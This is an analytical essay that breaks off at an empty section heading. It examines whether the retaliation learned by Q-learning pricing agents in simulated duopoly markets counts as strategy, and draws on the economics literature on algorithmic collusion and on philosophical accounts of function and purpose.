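# Whether learned retaliation in model-free pricing agents counts as instrumental strategy

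## Pricing agents that look up last period's prices, and what is in dispute

Economists study automated pricing by letting simple learning programs compete in simulated markets. Each program tries different prices and records the profit that followed. Pairs of these programs often settle on prices well above the competitive level. If one then undercuts the other, the other usually responds with a low price, and after a few periods both prices climb back. This response is commonly called retaliation, though the term need only mean charging a low price after a rival has cut its price.

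Researchers disagree about what the retaliation amounts to. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) interprets it as punishment that keeps prices high by making undercutting unprofitable, and describes a program that the researchers had just forced to undercut as "anticipating the punishment". *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) replies that rules that form no punishment scheme can produce the same sequence of prices, and that algorithms are "simply doing what they are programmed to do". *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reproduces the retaliation in nearly all of 1,024 trained pairs but finds no punishment mechanism behind it. The disagreement is partly about what happens in the simulations and partly about what the word "strategy" requires.

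### The pricing game

Two firms sell products that are close but imperfect substitutes. Each period, they set prices simultaneously, and each earns its margin on every unit it sells. Most of this research uses a version in which a unit costs 1 to make, and den Boer and colleagues give the benchmark figures for it. If each firm sets the price that earns it the most given the other's price, both charge about 1.47, the competitive or Nash price, and each earns 0.223 per period. If they maximise their joint profit, both charge about 1.93, the monopoly price, and each earns 0.338, which is 51 percent more.

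If only the present period counts, neither firm has a reason to stay at 1.93. A firm that cuts its price draws enough customers from its rival to more than make up for the thinner margin. Even a cut to 1.47 raises its profit for the period to 0.368. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes the general form of this problem, the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had.

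When firms set prices repeatedly, undercutting can become unprofitable because the rival can respond. Suppose the rival follows the grim trigger, pricing high only while both firms priced high last period, so that one cut leads to low prices for good. A cut then raises profit for one period and lowers it in all later ones. How much those later profits count depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 by which a profit is multiplied for each period of delay. At δ = 0.95, a profit of 1 counts as 0.95 if it arrives next period and as about 0.60 if it arrives in ten. According to Calvano and colleagues, the grim trigger makes undercutting from the monopoly price unprofitable in their market when δ is above roughly 0.4. A manager who works this out will leave the price alone, deterred by the low prices that would follow a cut. The programs don't work anything out in advance, so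 their similar-looking conduct needs explaining.

### The value table and how it changes

The programs use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. It estimates the long-run discounted reward of each action in each situation, and a pricing agent stores these estimates in a value table. Each row is a state, the pair of prices that the two firms charged last period, and each column is a price the agent could charge now. Each entry estimates the total discounted profit from charging that price in that state and then choosing the price with the highest entry in every later period.

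Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, break the procedure into steps, which carry over directly to prices. The program finds the row for last period's prices. It charges a price, normally the one with the highest entry in that row. It then receives a profit and observes the rival's price, which together with its own price fixes the next row. Finally it revises the single entry it has just used:

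Q(s,a) ← (1−α)·Q(s,a) + α·[profit + δ·max Q(s′,·)]

Here s is the old row, a is the price charged, s′ is the new row, and max Q(s′,·) is the highest entry in the new row. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the value in brackets, which is the profit just earned plus a discounted estimate of later profits. The part of an entry that comes from later periods is its continuation value.

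Suppose, with invented numbers, that α = 0.1, δ = 0.9, and both firms charged a high price last period. In the row for those prices, the entry for the high price is 99 and the entry for a low price is 100, so the program undercuts. The rival, choosing at the same time, still charges the high price, so the program earns 12 instead of the 10 it would have earned by staying high. Suppose also that the highest entry in the next row, "own price low, rival's price high", is 80 because poor profits followed earlier visits to that row. The term in brackets is then 12 + 0.9 × 80 = 84, and the entry for the low price becomes 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 84 = 98.4.

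The table's entry for the low price is now below 99, so the next time the program reaches this row it will charge the high price, although undercutting would earn more that period. This restraint and retaliation are the two behaviors that need explaining. The 80 brought the entry down, and it may well be low because the rival tends to answer cuts with low prices. But the table stores only the 80, and a slump in demand that regularly followed the same pair of prices would have left the same number.

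A program that always charged the price with the highest entry would never learn about the other prices, so pricing programs must sometimes pick a price at random. In the usual design, the probability of a random pick in period t is e^(−βt), which starts at 1 and falls towards zero.

Watkins and Dayan proved that the table's entries approach their optimal values if the learning rates are suitable, the program keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely, and the environment stays fixed. A rival that is also learning violates the last condition, because its reply to a given pair of prices shifts as its table changes. There is therefore no theoretical guarantee that two such programs will settle down, or that the rules they settle on will be good replies to each other, so researchers have to check afterwards.

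### The standard set-up

Calvano and colleagues gave each program 15 evenly spaced prices, from 1.43, just below the competitive price, to 1.97, just above the monopoly price. With a memory of one period there are 15 × 15 = 225 states, and with 15 possible prices in each state the table has 3,375 entries. In their main experiment α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and β is 4 × 10⁻⁶. At that β, half of all choices are still random after about 173,000 periods and just under 2 percent after a million. Through random choices alone, the program visits each entry about 20 times. Calvano and colleagues count a pair as settled once the highest entry in every row of both tables has stayed the same for 100,000 consecutive periods, which typically takes from several hundred thousand periods to a few million. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) still uses these parameters as its baseline.

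Each entry in the table starts as the discounted profit that its price would earn against a rival pricing at random. (Den Boer and colleagues object that a firm could not compute this without already knowing its demand.) This calculation doesn't use last period's prices, so all 225 rows start out identical. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that the best price against a random rival is 1.58, so an untrained agent would charge 1.58 whatever last period's prices were, including after a price cut. Any retaliation by a trained agent therefore comes from the updates made during training.

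### What "model-free" leaves out

Watkins and Dayan call Q-learning model-free because it learns from the consequences of actions without building maps of its domain. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* explains that a model-based program also stores the states each action can lead to, their probabilities, and the rewards that come with them. The program can use this information to calculate what an action is worth before trying it. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, describe this calculation as a search through a tree of possible future states.

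A model-based pricing agent would store predictions such as "if I charge 1.50 now, the rival will charge 1.55 next period". No entry in a value table is a prediction of this kind. The rival's price only helps to pick out the row and affects the agent's profit. Calvano and colleagues likewise say that their programs treat rivals' actions "just like any other possibly relevant state variable". The update rule would run unchanged if yesterday's temperature, sorted into 15 bands, replaced the rival's last price.

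If the rival's owner installs new software that never responds to price cuts, a model-based agent told this one fact could recalculate and start undercutting at once. But a model-free system, according to *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, cannot adjust until it has directly experienced the long-term consequences. The pricing program would have to undercut, collect the profits, and revise its entries one at a time. If it has already stopped picking prices at random, it may never undercut at all.

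### The learner and the frozen table

The learner is the whole program, including the update rule and the random picks. To see what it has learned, experimenters usually switch both off, which leaves a frozen table. The program then charges the price with the highest entry in the current row. den Boer and colleagues distinguish the two by their inputs. A learning algorithm sets a price from all the data so far, whereas a "strategy" of the kind Q-learning arrives at sets a price from last period's two prices. When two frozen tables play each other, there are 225 states and no randomness, so the prices must eventually repeat. In 60 percent of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's pairs, they settle on one fixed pair of prices.

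While an agent is still learning, the consequences of a low price change the table that produced it and may change the rival's table too. Once the table is frozen, the consequences of its prices no longer change it, so any purpose its retaliation has must lie in the stored numbers or in the learning history that produced them.

The frozen table is probably also closer to what a firm would deploy. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes Q-learning as too slow to learn in a live market, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso assume that firms will train their programs offline. den Boer and colleagues doubt that this would work, since a firm can learn real demand only from real customers.

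### Three senses of "strategy"

In game theory, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a strategy as a program that specifies which action a player takes at every point where she might have to choose. Any frozen table meets this definition, even one filled with random prices, because it gives a price for each of the 225 states. It covers every possible history by ignoring all but the last period. There are 15²²⁵ such tables, and since all of them are strategies in this sense, the label doesn't distinguish one from another. One can still ask whether a table responds to price cuts in a way that makes them unprofitable.

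People also call a rule a strategy when it exists because of its effects. The same encyclopedia entry allows for this usage, saying that natural, cultural or market selection may build economically rational dispositions and that an action can count as chosen without any deliberation. For a pricing agent, the question is whether the low price came to have the highest value in its row of the table because of how low prices affected the rival's later conduct. The finished table alone can't show this, because someone could type in the same 3,375 numbers by hand, and the copy would set identical prices but have a quite different history.

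People usually call behaviour strategic only if the agent acts as it does because it expects a certain effect. Dolan and Dayan report two criteria that psychologists apply to goal-directed behaviour. The behaviour should reflect knowledge of how the action relates to its outcome, and the agent should want that outcome at the moment of choice. For the pricing program, the question is whether anything in it represents the rival's response when it looks up the low price, and whether it would charge a different price if that response were no longer worth having. "Instrumental strategy" suggests conduct chosen for the sake of an effect that serves some further end. Part of the dispute is whether such conduct requires a representation of the effect, or only a history in which the behaviour was selected because of that effect.

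There are four proposed answers, some of which are compatible; a habit, for instance, may exist because of its consequences. The first is that retaliation is a strategy, a punishment that keeps prices high by making price cuts unprofitable. The second is that retaliation is selected by its consequences, with low prices becoming the highest-valued entries in certain rows of the table because of what followed them, without any foresight. The third is that retaliation is a habit, in which past profit has tied a low price to a particular pair of last-period prices, and the program will keep charging it whether or not doing so still brings any benefit. The fourth is that retaliation is a by-product of learning, in which two programs that update their tables side by side and explore less and less get stuck at high prices, and the low prices after a cut do nothing to keep them there.

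## The case that retaliation is strategy

Economists who call the retaliation a strategy define collusion by the rules firms follow, not by how high prices are. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, points out that a government price floor can lift every firm's price above the competitive level without any firm colluding. He defines firms as colluding when they follow rules that reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for undercutting. The punishment must cost a firm more than it gains by undercutting, and each firm must find it worthwhile to carry out the punishment, since no court will enforce it.

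Calvano and colleagues adopt this definition partly because competition authorities would have little to fear from software that kept prices high only because it missed profitable price cuts. Firms would soon discard such software. They therefore claim not only that their own agents charge high prices, but also that undercutting would lose an agent money because of how the other agent responds.

### Profits and best replies

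Calvano and colleagues tested every combination of 100 values of the learning rate α and 100 values of β, which sets how quickly random price choices decline. For each combination, they ran 1,000 sessions with a new pair of agents in each, and nearly all the sessions met the 100,000-period standard for convergence.

They measured the profit gain, Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ), where π is the average profit per firm after the agents settle, πᴺ is the competitive profit and πᴹ is the monopoly profit. A gain of 0 means full competition and a gain of 1 means full monopoly. Across the grid, the average gain was between 70 and 90 percent. In the main experiment it was 85 percent, a profit of about 0.32 per firm per period.

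High profits alone do not satisfy the definition, so they also checked whether each agent's rule was a best reply to the other's. Once the rival's table is frozen, the environment stops changing, and one can calculate exactly what every price is worth in every state. In about half of the sessions, both agents were playing best replies on the path of play, meaning the states the pair visits after settling. The other sessions came close. Averaged over all of them, a perfect reply would have added only 0.2 percent to an agent's profit, and in many cases the agent had settled one step of the price grid away from the best price.

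This result is more relevant to restraint than to retaliation. In settled play prices stay high, so the agents never use the rows of the table that produce retaliation. Subgame perfection, a stricter standard, requires a best reply in those rows too. The pairs very rarely met it, although the average shortfall across all 225 rows was below 2 percent. Harrington's condition that punishing be worthwhile for the punisher therefore holds only approximately.

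### The forced price cut test

Calvano and colleagues tested what an agent would lose by undercutting its rival. They took pairs of trained agents that had settled on prices and, for one period, made one agent charge the price that earns the most against the rival's settled price. They then let that agent choose prices from its table again and recorded what both agents charged.

When two agents settled on the same price, that price was most often 1.78. When one agent was then forced to cut its price, the other lowered its own by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.55. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within 5 to 7 periods, and the agent that had cut earned 3 to 4 percent less discounted profit than if it had not. That loss is a share of all future profit, and at δ = 0.95 the discount weights add up to 20, so it equals between 60 and 80 percent of one period's profit.

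The simulated market's demand formula shows why a price cut loses money. When both firms charge 1.78, each earns about 0.323 per period. A firm that cuts to 1.62 while its rival stays at 1.78 earns about 0.355. In the next period both charge around 1.55, and each earns about 0.254. Compared with staying at 1.78, the firm that cut its price gains 0.032 in the first period and loses 0.069 in the second, and it loses more while prices recover.

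Calvano and colleagues report that the response made a price cut unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. Their online appendix gives 93.6 percent for the main setting as a whole, a difference too small to affect the argument. The size of the cut hardly affected the response. The other agent lowered its price from 1.78 by about 13 percent whether the first agent had cut to 1.43 or only to 1.74.

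None of the pairs learned the grim trigger. Calvano and colleagues explain that a randomly chosen price would sooner or later have set it off and trapped both agents at low prices. The rules the agents did learn recover from accidents. In 92 percent of sessions, prices return to the settled level from any of the 225 states. On the strategic reading, one would expect training full of accidental cuts to produce this kind of punishment, because it makes the cut unprofitable and then lets high profits resume.

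*Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) found similar conduct in a simpler market with six possible prices and 60 simulated buyers who all take the cheapest offer. Q-learning agents again learned to answer price cuts with low prices. The most successful ones followed a win-stay, lose-shift rule, pricing high if both firms chose the same price last period and low otherwise.

Across the grid of learning settings, harsher retaliation was correlated with higher profits, at 0.76. But in two of Calvano and colleagues' extensions, high prices survived without much effective punishment. When the agents remembered two periods instead of one, the profit gain was still 57 percent, but a forced price cut was unprofitable in only 44 percent of sessions. When a third firm entered and left the market at random, about every 1,000 periods, the figures were 58 and 43 percent. Calvano and colleagues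 attribute the weaker results largely to the agents exploring their bigger tables too thinly. They may be right, but deterrence cannot explain high prices in sessions where a cut would have been profitable.

### Removing memory or patience

Calvano and colleagues tested agents that could not react to past prices, and agents with δ so low that later profits hardly counted. High prices should disappear in both cases if later low prices make undercutting unprofitable.

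An agent without memory has a table with a single row of 15 entries, so it charges the same price whatever its rival did last period and cannot punish. Pairs of such agents reached an average profit gain of 18.5 percent. This overstates how far they were from competing, because the price grid does not contain the exact competitive price, and settling on the next price up already yields a gain of about 12 percent. These runs also used a different learning rate and set δ to 0, so they do not isolate the effect of memory.

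With memory restored, Calvano and colleagues varied δ, the weight the agents put on later profit. As δ fell, the profit gain dropped smoothly from over 80 percent to 16 percent at δ = 0.35. Below a δ of roughly 0.4, even the grim trigger cannot protect the monopoly price. The agents' restraint largely disappeared even though the firms' costs, customers and available prices stayed the same. If the agents had kept prices high simply because they could not find the profitable cuts, it is hard to see why putting less weight on the future would have helped them do so.

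As δ fell further, though, the profit gain began to rise again slightly. The theory predicts the opposite, since a threat of low prices next period should matter even less. Calvano and colleagues suggest that δ also changes how fast new profits replace old information in the table. An agent that earns a steady profit π has an entry of about π/(1−δ), and each update contributes απ of newly earned profit. New information therefore makes up a share α(1−δ) of the entry. With α = 0.15, that share is 0.75 percent at δ = 0.95, almost 10 percent at δ = 0.35 and 15 percent at δ = 0. When the latest profits have this much weight, a rival's random choices can easily distort the entries.

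The suggestion is plausible, but it weakens the main result. If lowering δ makes the table lose old information faster, then the fall from over 80 percent to 16 percent followed two changes, only one of which was a change in incentives. Losing information faster might also stop agents from learning to sustain high prices.

### Genuine and spurious collusion

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes later showed that some Q-learning agents reach high prices even when they have no memory or care only about the current period. In *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021) replied that agents which cannot react to past prices cannot collude, however high their prices. In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) restated the distinction, calling collusion genuine if agents don't cut prices because they "anticipate retaliatory responses by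 rivals", and spurious if they are only missing a chance to earn more.

They traced the spurious cases to the way the agents explored. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had used optimistic initialisation, in which every value estimate starts far too high. When the agent tries a price, it earns less than estimated, lowers that estimate, and moves on to a price it has not yet marked down. The agent therefore works through the prices systematically instead of picking at random, and it can stop exploring before it has found the profitable price cuts.

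Calvano and colleagues compared random exploration with optimistic initialisation in a market for identical products that cost 1 to make and that buyers value at 2. Agents without memory that explored at random almost always settled on a price of about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. With optimistic initialisation, they settled on much higher prices. The same contrast appeared when agents had a one-period memory but δ was close to 0. Patient agents with memory and random exploration earned more than 80 percent of monopoly profits. When the researchers forced a price cut, these patient agents retaliated, but the agents in the spurious cases did not.

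Optimistic initialisation does not always produce spurious collusion. In one variant of the 2020 experiment, Calvano and colleagues gave patient agents with memory high starting values and no random picks. The profit gain reached 98 percent, and forced price cuts were unprofitable in 95 percent of sessions. Those agents pass the test for genuine collusion, although they used the kind of exploration that, according to the 2023 paper, causes spurious collusion.

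The 2023 wording also requires more than the test can show. A forced price cut shows whether the rival responds and whether the response makes the cut unprofitable, but not whether the agent refrains from cutting because it anticipates that response. Evidence of anticipation has to come from two details in the 2020 results.

### Overshooting and "anticipating"

Suppose both agents have settled on a price of 1.78 and the researchers force one of them down to 1.74. In the next period both charge about 1.55, far below the imposed price. Calvano and colleagues call this overshooting. They argue that it would be hard to explain if the two tables formed a stable system that mechanically drifts back to its resting point after a disturbance. In such a system, prices would start rising back toward 1.78 instead of falling further. Punishment, by contrast, has to be large compared with the gain from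 cutting, so a tiny cut may well bring a big response.

The argument rules out the marble analogy, but not every mechanical explanation. Two frozen tables can map any pair of prices to any other pair, so they need not return by the shortest path. Even tables filled in at random could overshoot. The overshooting is informative because so many trained pairs of tables do it, and in a direction that makes price cuts unprofitable, but it doesn't show how the low entries got there.

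Calvano and colleagues also look at the agent that was forced to cut its price. When it regains control, the last recorded prices are its own 1.74 and the rival's 1.78, and the rival has not yet reacted. The agent still drops to about 1.55 in the same period as the rival does. The researchers conclude in a footnote that the agent must be anticipating the punishment, because it would otherwise have no reason to lower its price while the rival's was still high.

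Undercutting a high price is always profitable in the short run. Against a rival that stays at 1.78, the most profitable price for a single period is about 1.6, so an agent that expected no reaction and ignored the future would also have cut its price. The puzzle is the difference between two rows of the same table. When both firms last charged 1.78, the agent holds its price. When it last charged 1.74 and the rival charged 1.78, it drops to 1.55, although the rival's last price is the same in both rows. An agent that expected the rival to hold in the first case and retaliate in the second would behave this way. If the rival is about to charge 1.55, the agent earns about 0.199 for the period by staying at 1.78 and about 0.254 by matching the rival's price.

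The table contains no such expectation. During training the agent reached the second row many times, usually after randomly cutting its own price, and by the later stages the rival tended to price low in the next period. A high price in that row earned poor profits, so the updates lowered its entry. The drop to 1.55 fits what the rival is about to do because the rival's earlier behavior shaped the entries. One can call this fit anticipation, but the agent does not forecast the rival's price when it sets its own.

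### Strategy without an inner model

Defenders of the strategic view can accept all this, because in game theory a strategy is only a rule for choosing actions, and an equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. Neither definition depends on what goes on inside a player. Economists apply both to firms without examining how managers think, and they have no obvious reason to ask more of software. A program's strategy may even be easier to identify than a manager's. Harrington notes that investigators have to infer a manager's strategy from behaviour, but can in principle read a program's rule from its code or feed the program prices and record its output.

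Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, work with these definitions. They study a learner that plays against a copy of itself, with one shared table and two possible actions, which here stand for a high and a low price. They prove that, if the starting values are high enough and certain other conditions hold, the learner moves from always pricing low to win-stay, lose-shift. Two players who follow that rule are in a subgame-perfect equilibrium if

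δ > (profit from cutting alone − profit when both price high) / (profit when both price high − profit when both price low)

and random picks are rare enough. The top of the fraction is what a cut gains now, and the bottom is what one period of low prices costs afterwards. Bertrand and colleagues call high prices backed by this kind of retaliation a "more strategic form of cooperation" than high prices without it, because neither player can gain by departing alone.

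An example of Harrington's shows that whether low prices deter cuts depends on the market's payoffs. Each firm earns 4 if both price high and 2 if both price low, and a firm that cuts alone earns 6. Harrington suggests that win-stay, lose-shift is stable here if the agents give enough weight to the future, but this would require the discount factor δ to exceed (6 − 4)/(4 − 2) = 1, which is impossible. A cut gains the firm 2 now and loses it 2 in the next period, when 2 is worth less, so cutting is always profitable. If the lone cutter earned 5 instead, the rule would be stable for any δ above one half. The agents could use identical tables in both markets and answer a cut with the same low prices, but those prices would deter cuts only in the second. On the game-theoretic view, then, inspecting the table alone could not show whether its low prices work as a deterrent.

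The view does not claim that the agents plan, or that an agent's rule would work against rivals other than the one it trained with. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, a short article for competition lawyers, write that collusion between algorithms "may be completely unpremeditated", whereas people who collude tacitly must know what they are doing. In 2023 Calvano and colleagues added that the agents have no analytical grasp of their strategic environment, when discussing the finding that agents lower their prices after a rival raises its price as well as after a rival cuts it. They maintain that cutting prices in response to an increase is still consistent with genuine collusion, since the grim trigger does the same, but they find it puzzling that agents learn to do this by trial and error.

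Harrington separates strategy from understanding more sharply. Harrington writes that a pricing program refrains from cutting its price because it "implicitly anticipates a retaliatory response". But the same article cites John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese correctly answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. Pricing programs could likewise coordinate on high prices without understanding that they are restraining competition. American courts look for a "meeting of minds" before finding an unlawful agreement, and Harrington concludes that firms whose programs collude in this way have probably not broken the law.

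## The case that retaliation exists because of its consequences

On Harrington's view, pricing programs have a strategy that they do not understand. Several philosophers argue that a behaviour can also have a purpose that no one has in mind, because its purpose depends on how it came about. On their account, the purpose of a pricing agent's retaliation would depend on the training run, in which profits raised and lowered the entries of the value table.

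### Purpose as a matter of history

The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1976 that a creature does B for the sake of G if "B tends to bring about G" and B occurs because it tends to bring about G (quoted in Trusted 1987, *Teleological Explanations*). Under his similar formula for functions, the function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it results in Z. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, judged that much of the work since Wright's 1973 article on functions had in effect refined Wright's idea, even where its writers resisted that description.

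Suppose an agent sets its prices from a table filled at random, and the table happens to list a low price to charge after a rival cuts its own. Rivals learn not to cut. The low price tends to deter them, but it isn't in the table because it deters them, so by Wright's formula deterrence is not its purpose. In a trained table, the low price might be there because it deters cuts, and deterrence would then be its purpose.

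Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) describes how learning could make a behavior exist because of its consequences. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, explain the argument with a rat that learns to press a lever when a light comes on. The light produces a state in the rat's brain, and that state moves its paw. Dretske calls this the triggering cause. The brain state leads to a lever press rather than some other movement because, during training, a press brought food only when the light was on. This is the structuring cause. Dretske's later article *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* draws the same distinction for a computer cursor. The mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the structuring cause.

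Dretske writes that the rat's brain state was "recruited as a cause of M because of what it indicates about F", where M is the movement and F is the light. Indicating something here means only reliably occurring with it.

For the pricing agent, the trigger is last period's pair of prices. If its own price was high and its rival's was low, the agent looks up the row for that pair and chooses the low price, which has the highest entry there. The structuring cause is whatever happened in training to make that entry the highest.

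Butlin, in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, applies Dretske's account to machine learning and adds the requirement that an agent's training be sensitive to how its outputs change the inputs that come next. Programs trained on labelled examples also learn to give particular outputs for particular inputs, but Butlin argues that only reinforcement learners, such as Q-learning programs, meet this requirement and are agents. A pricing program meets it through the part of the update that uses the best entry in the row for the next state. With a discount factor of 0, that part vanishes and only immediate profit counts.

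Daniel Dennett uses the term "free-floating rationales" for reasons that explain a design without anyone having represented them. He compares them with centres of gravity, which asteroids had before there were physicists to calculate them. A New York Review of Books review of Dennett gives digesting a meal and moving the muscles that grasp a doorknob as examples of things people do for such reasons. A value table could likewise have the rationale "Charge a low price after a cut, or the rival will cut again". But one can think up such a rationale for almost any rule that works. Wright's "because" addresses this problem by making the rationale a claim about the training run, which could be false.

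### How training moves the entry for a low price after a cut

This claim is easiest to check in den Boer and colleagues' version of the market with only two prices, the competitive 1.47 and the monopoly 1.93. A firm that charges the high price while its rival charges the low one earns only 0.118. The learning rate and discount factor match the standard set-up, but exploration fades 25 times faster because the table has only eight entries.

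Suppose an agent charged the high price last period while its rival charged the low one. If the agent now charges the low price, it earns 0.223 if the rival does the same and 0.368 if the rival prices high. To update the table entry for the low price, the agent adds this profit to the discounted highest entry in the next row. The two new prices determine that row, so the rival's price affects the update through both the profit and the next row. The rival's later prices can affect the entry only after they have changed entries in the rows in between, which takes several visits.

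The agent charges the low price only if that price also has a higher entry than the high price in the same row. At the start, the low price's entry is 5.91 and the high price's is 4.56 in every row. Most of this lead is an artefact, because the starting value for the high price assumes that the agent will always charge it. A few dozen random tries correct this, and the lead settles at about 0.07 against a rival that still prices at random.

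The low price nevertheless keeps the higher estimated value after a cut. As exploration fades, most agents come to charge the low price in every row, and an agent that charges the high price against such a rival earns 0.118 instead of 0.223. If both agents charge the low price except when they pick at random, each tries the high price in the row for a cut about 800 times over the whole run. So the agent does try both prices there, and it settles on the low one because it earns more. But it would have learned this just as easily against a rival that charged the low price whatever anyone else did.

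### How two-price agents reach win-stay, lose-shift

With two prices, there are 16 possible rules and 256 pairs of rules. Den Boer and colleagues checked every pair and found that at most three are equilibria, depending on the discount factor and on how often the agents explore. In each equilibrium, both agents follow the same rule. They then ran 1,000 simulations.

| Rule of both agents | After both high | After a cut by either | After both low | Share of runs |
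|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift | high | low | high | 41% |
| Grim trigger | high | low | low | 2.4% |
| Always low | low | low | low | 3.6% |
| No equilibrium | varies | varies | varies | about 53% |

Win-stay, lose-shift becomes an equilibrium only once the probability that the rival picks its price at random falls below 0.292, just after period 12,308. Before then, the rival's next price depends too little on last period's prices for the rule to be profitable. Grim trigger becomes an equilibrium earlier, when that probability falls below 0.515, after period 6,633. In the simulations, almost no pair followed win-stay, lose-shift before period 12,308, and the pairs that ended up with it began following it between then and about period 40,000.

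At period 12,308, most agents charge the low price in every row. To switch to win-stay, lose-shift, both agents must come to favour the high price after both have charged it. Two always-low agents enter the row for that outcome only if both pick the high price at random in the same period. The chance of this is 2.1 percent per period at first and falls below one in ten thousand by period 40,000.

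Once the agents are in this row, a second joint high price raises the entry for the high price in both tables, and a joint low price lowers the entry for the low price in both. But if one agent cuts alone, its entry for the low price rises and the other agent's entry for the high price falls. Suppose the tables have settled at the values that always-low play has when 29.2 percent of picks are random. In this row, the entry for the low price is then 0.094 higher than the entry for the high price. A joint high price closes about 0.028 of that gap, so it would take about five of them, without setbacks in between, for the high price to have the larger entry.

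Both tables also have to change at nearly the same time. If only one does, its agent earns 0.118 by charging the high price against a rival's low price, and soon reverts. The row "both low" must change as well. A joint random pick can change that row too, because such a pick now leads into a stretch of high prices.

Den Boer and colleagues found that making exploration last 100 times longer raised the combined share of grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift only from 46 to 55 percent. Ending it ten times sooner cut the share to 16 percent, and ending it a hundred times sooner cut it to 1 percent. This pattern would appear if agents found a rule by trial and kept it because it was profitable, but also if the rule depended on a rare coincidence, which needs time to occur.

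### What the profits selected

When an always-low pair moves to win-stay, lose-shift, it changes its price in two rows, "both high" and "both low". Its response to a price cut is to charge the low price both before and after the move. That response therefore existed before there were any high prices to protect, so it cannot have arisen by protecting them.

Defenders of the historical view have a good reply. Wright's formula concerns why the behaviour occurs, and a behaviour that began for one reason can persist for another. If a pair adopts win-stay, lose-shift as early as possible, each agent still makes about 2,900 random picks afterwards. Half of these match the price the agent would have charged anyway, and most of the rest are cuts. Even if the pair adopts the strategy at period 40,000, each agent still departs from that price at random about 90 times. Twenty updates are enough to replace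 96 percent of an entry's old value. By the end of training, the entry for a low price after a cut therefore mostly reflects what followed such prices when both agents were already holding prices high. If the high price had done better after a cut, the agents would have learned to charge it instead.

Retaliation was followed by a return to high prices. Under win-stay, lose-shift, when both agents charge a low price in the period after a cut, both return to the high price in the next. Under Wright's formula, retaliation could therefore count as being for the sake of restoring high prices, provided this effect helped reinforce it. Whether it did depends on how the entry divides between present and future profit.

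Deterrence is harder to establish as the purpose of retaliation. When low prices make a cut unprofitable, the agent that cut lowers the entry for cutting in its own table. The agent that retaliated benefits later, because its rival cuts less often. But that benefit raises the value of being at high prices in general, so it raises the retaliator's entries for both possible responses to a cut, the low price and the high one. Deterrence would be the purpose in Wright's sense only if it had favoured the low price over the high one.

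Restraint has the opposite history. The high price first became the highest-valued action in the row "both high" because both agents happened to pick it at random, and the rival's high price was not an effect of the agent's own. Restraint could still exist because of its consequences, since useful mutations also begin as accidents. Once both agents follow the rule, keeping the price high after both have charged the high price does lead the rival to charge it again, while a cut leads to a period of low prices. Later updates confirm the high price for that reason. The rival's retaliation is thus part of the reason an agent doesn't cut its price, even if this effect is not why the rival retaliates.

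It's unclear how far this carries over to 15 prices. In the standard set-up, untrained agents charge 1.58 in every row, and trained agents typically respond to a cut by charging about 1.55, only one step lower on the price grid. Training may have changed their price at the settled row far more than their price after a cut. But training also updated the entries in the rows after a cut, perhaps several times in different directions, so the similarity doesn't show that the low price is left over from the start.

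### A proof in which nothing reinforces retaliation

In the proof by Bertrand and colleagues, the firms do not need luck to change prices in the same period, because they share one table. The simplest version has no random picks, and both firms start out having charged the low price.

The starting values are higher than the profits that always-low play can support. As both firms keep charging the low price, its entry in the row "both low" falls towards its true value. Once it drops below the entry for the high price, which has not been updated, both firms switch to the high price. In the row "both high", the low price still has the higher entry, so they switch back the next period. For a while they alternate, following a rule that Bertrand and colleagues call lose-shift. This lowers the low price's entry in the row "both high" until it falls below the entry for the high price, which has not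 been updated in that row either. From then on both firms stay at the high price.

The two firms never charge different prices during this process, so the program never visits or updates the rows that follow a cut. The final rule retaliates, and the retaliation would make cuts unprofitable, but it has never had any consequences that could have shaped the table. By Wright's formula, the retaliation has no purpose, even though the final rule is the same win-stay, lose-shift rule that den Boer and colleagues' agents reach through thousands of random picks.

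Allowing rare random picks changes this only slightly. The first stage of the proof then shows that the picks are too few, and each update too small, to dislodge the low price in the rows after a cut. The guarantee also becomes weaker, because with high probability the learner reaches either lose-shift, which is not an equilibrium, or win-stay, lose-shift. In simulations with 100 runs per setting, small learning rates and little exploration made high prices likely, but agents that departed from their best price a fifth of the time never reached high prices.

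The other assumptions are also restrictive. The high price must start with a larger value after two high prices than after two low ones, which rules out the standard set-up, where all rows of the table start identical. Bertrand and colleagues call the shared table crucial to the proof. They cite simulations in which agents with separate tables still cooperate most of the time, but move between several rules.

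They also tried a neural network in place of the table, and retaliation developed differently. The network first learned to charge low prices in every row. It then began to charge the high price after a cut, and later in the other rows. It returned to low prices after a cut only around the 6,000th step, when high prices were already established. In that run, experience did select retaliation over an alternative that the network had adopted, so Wright's "because" can refer to that selection.

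### Purpose after the table is frozen

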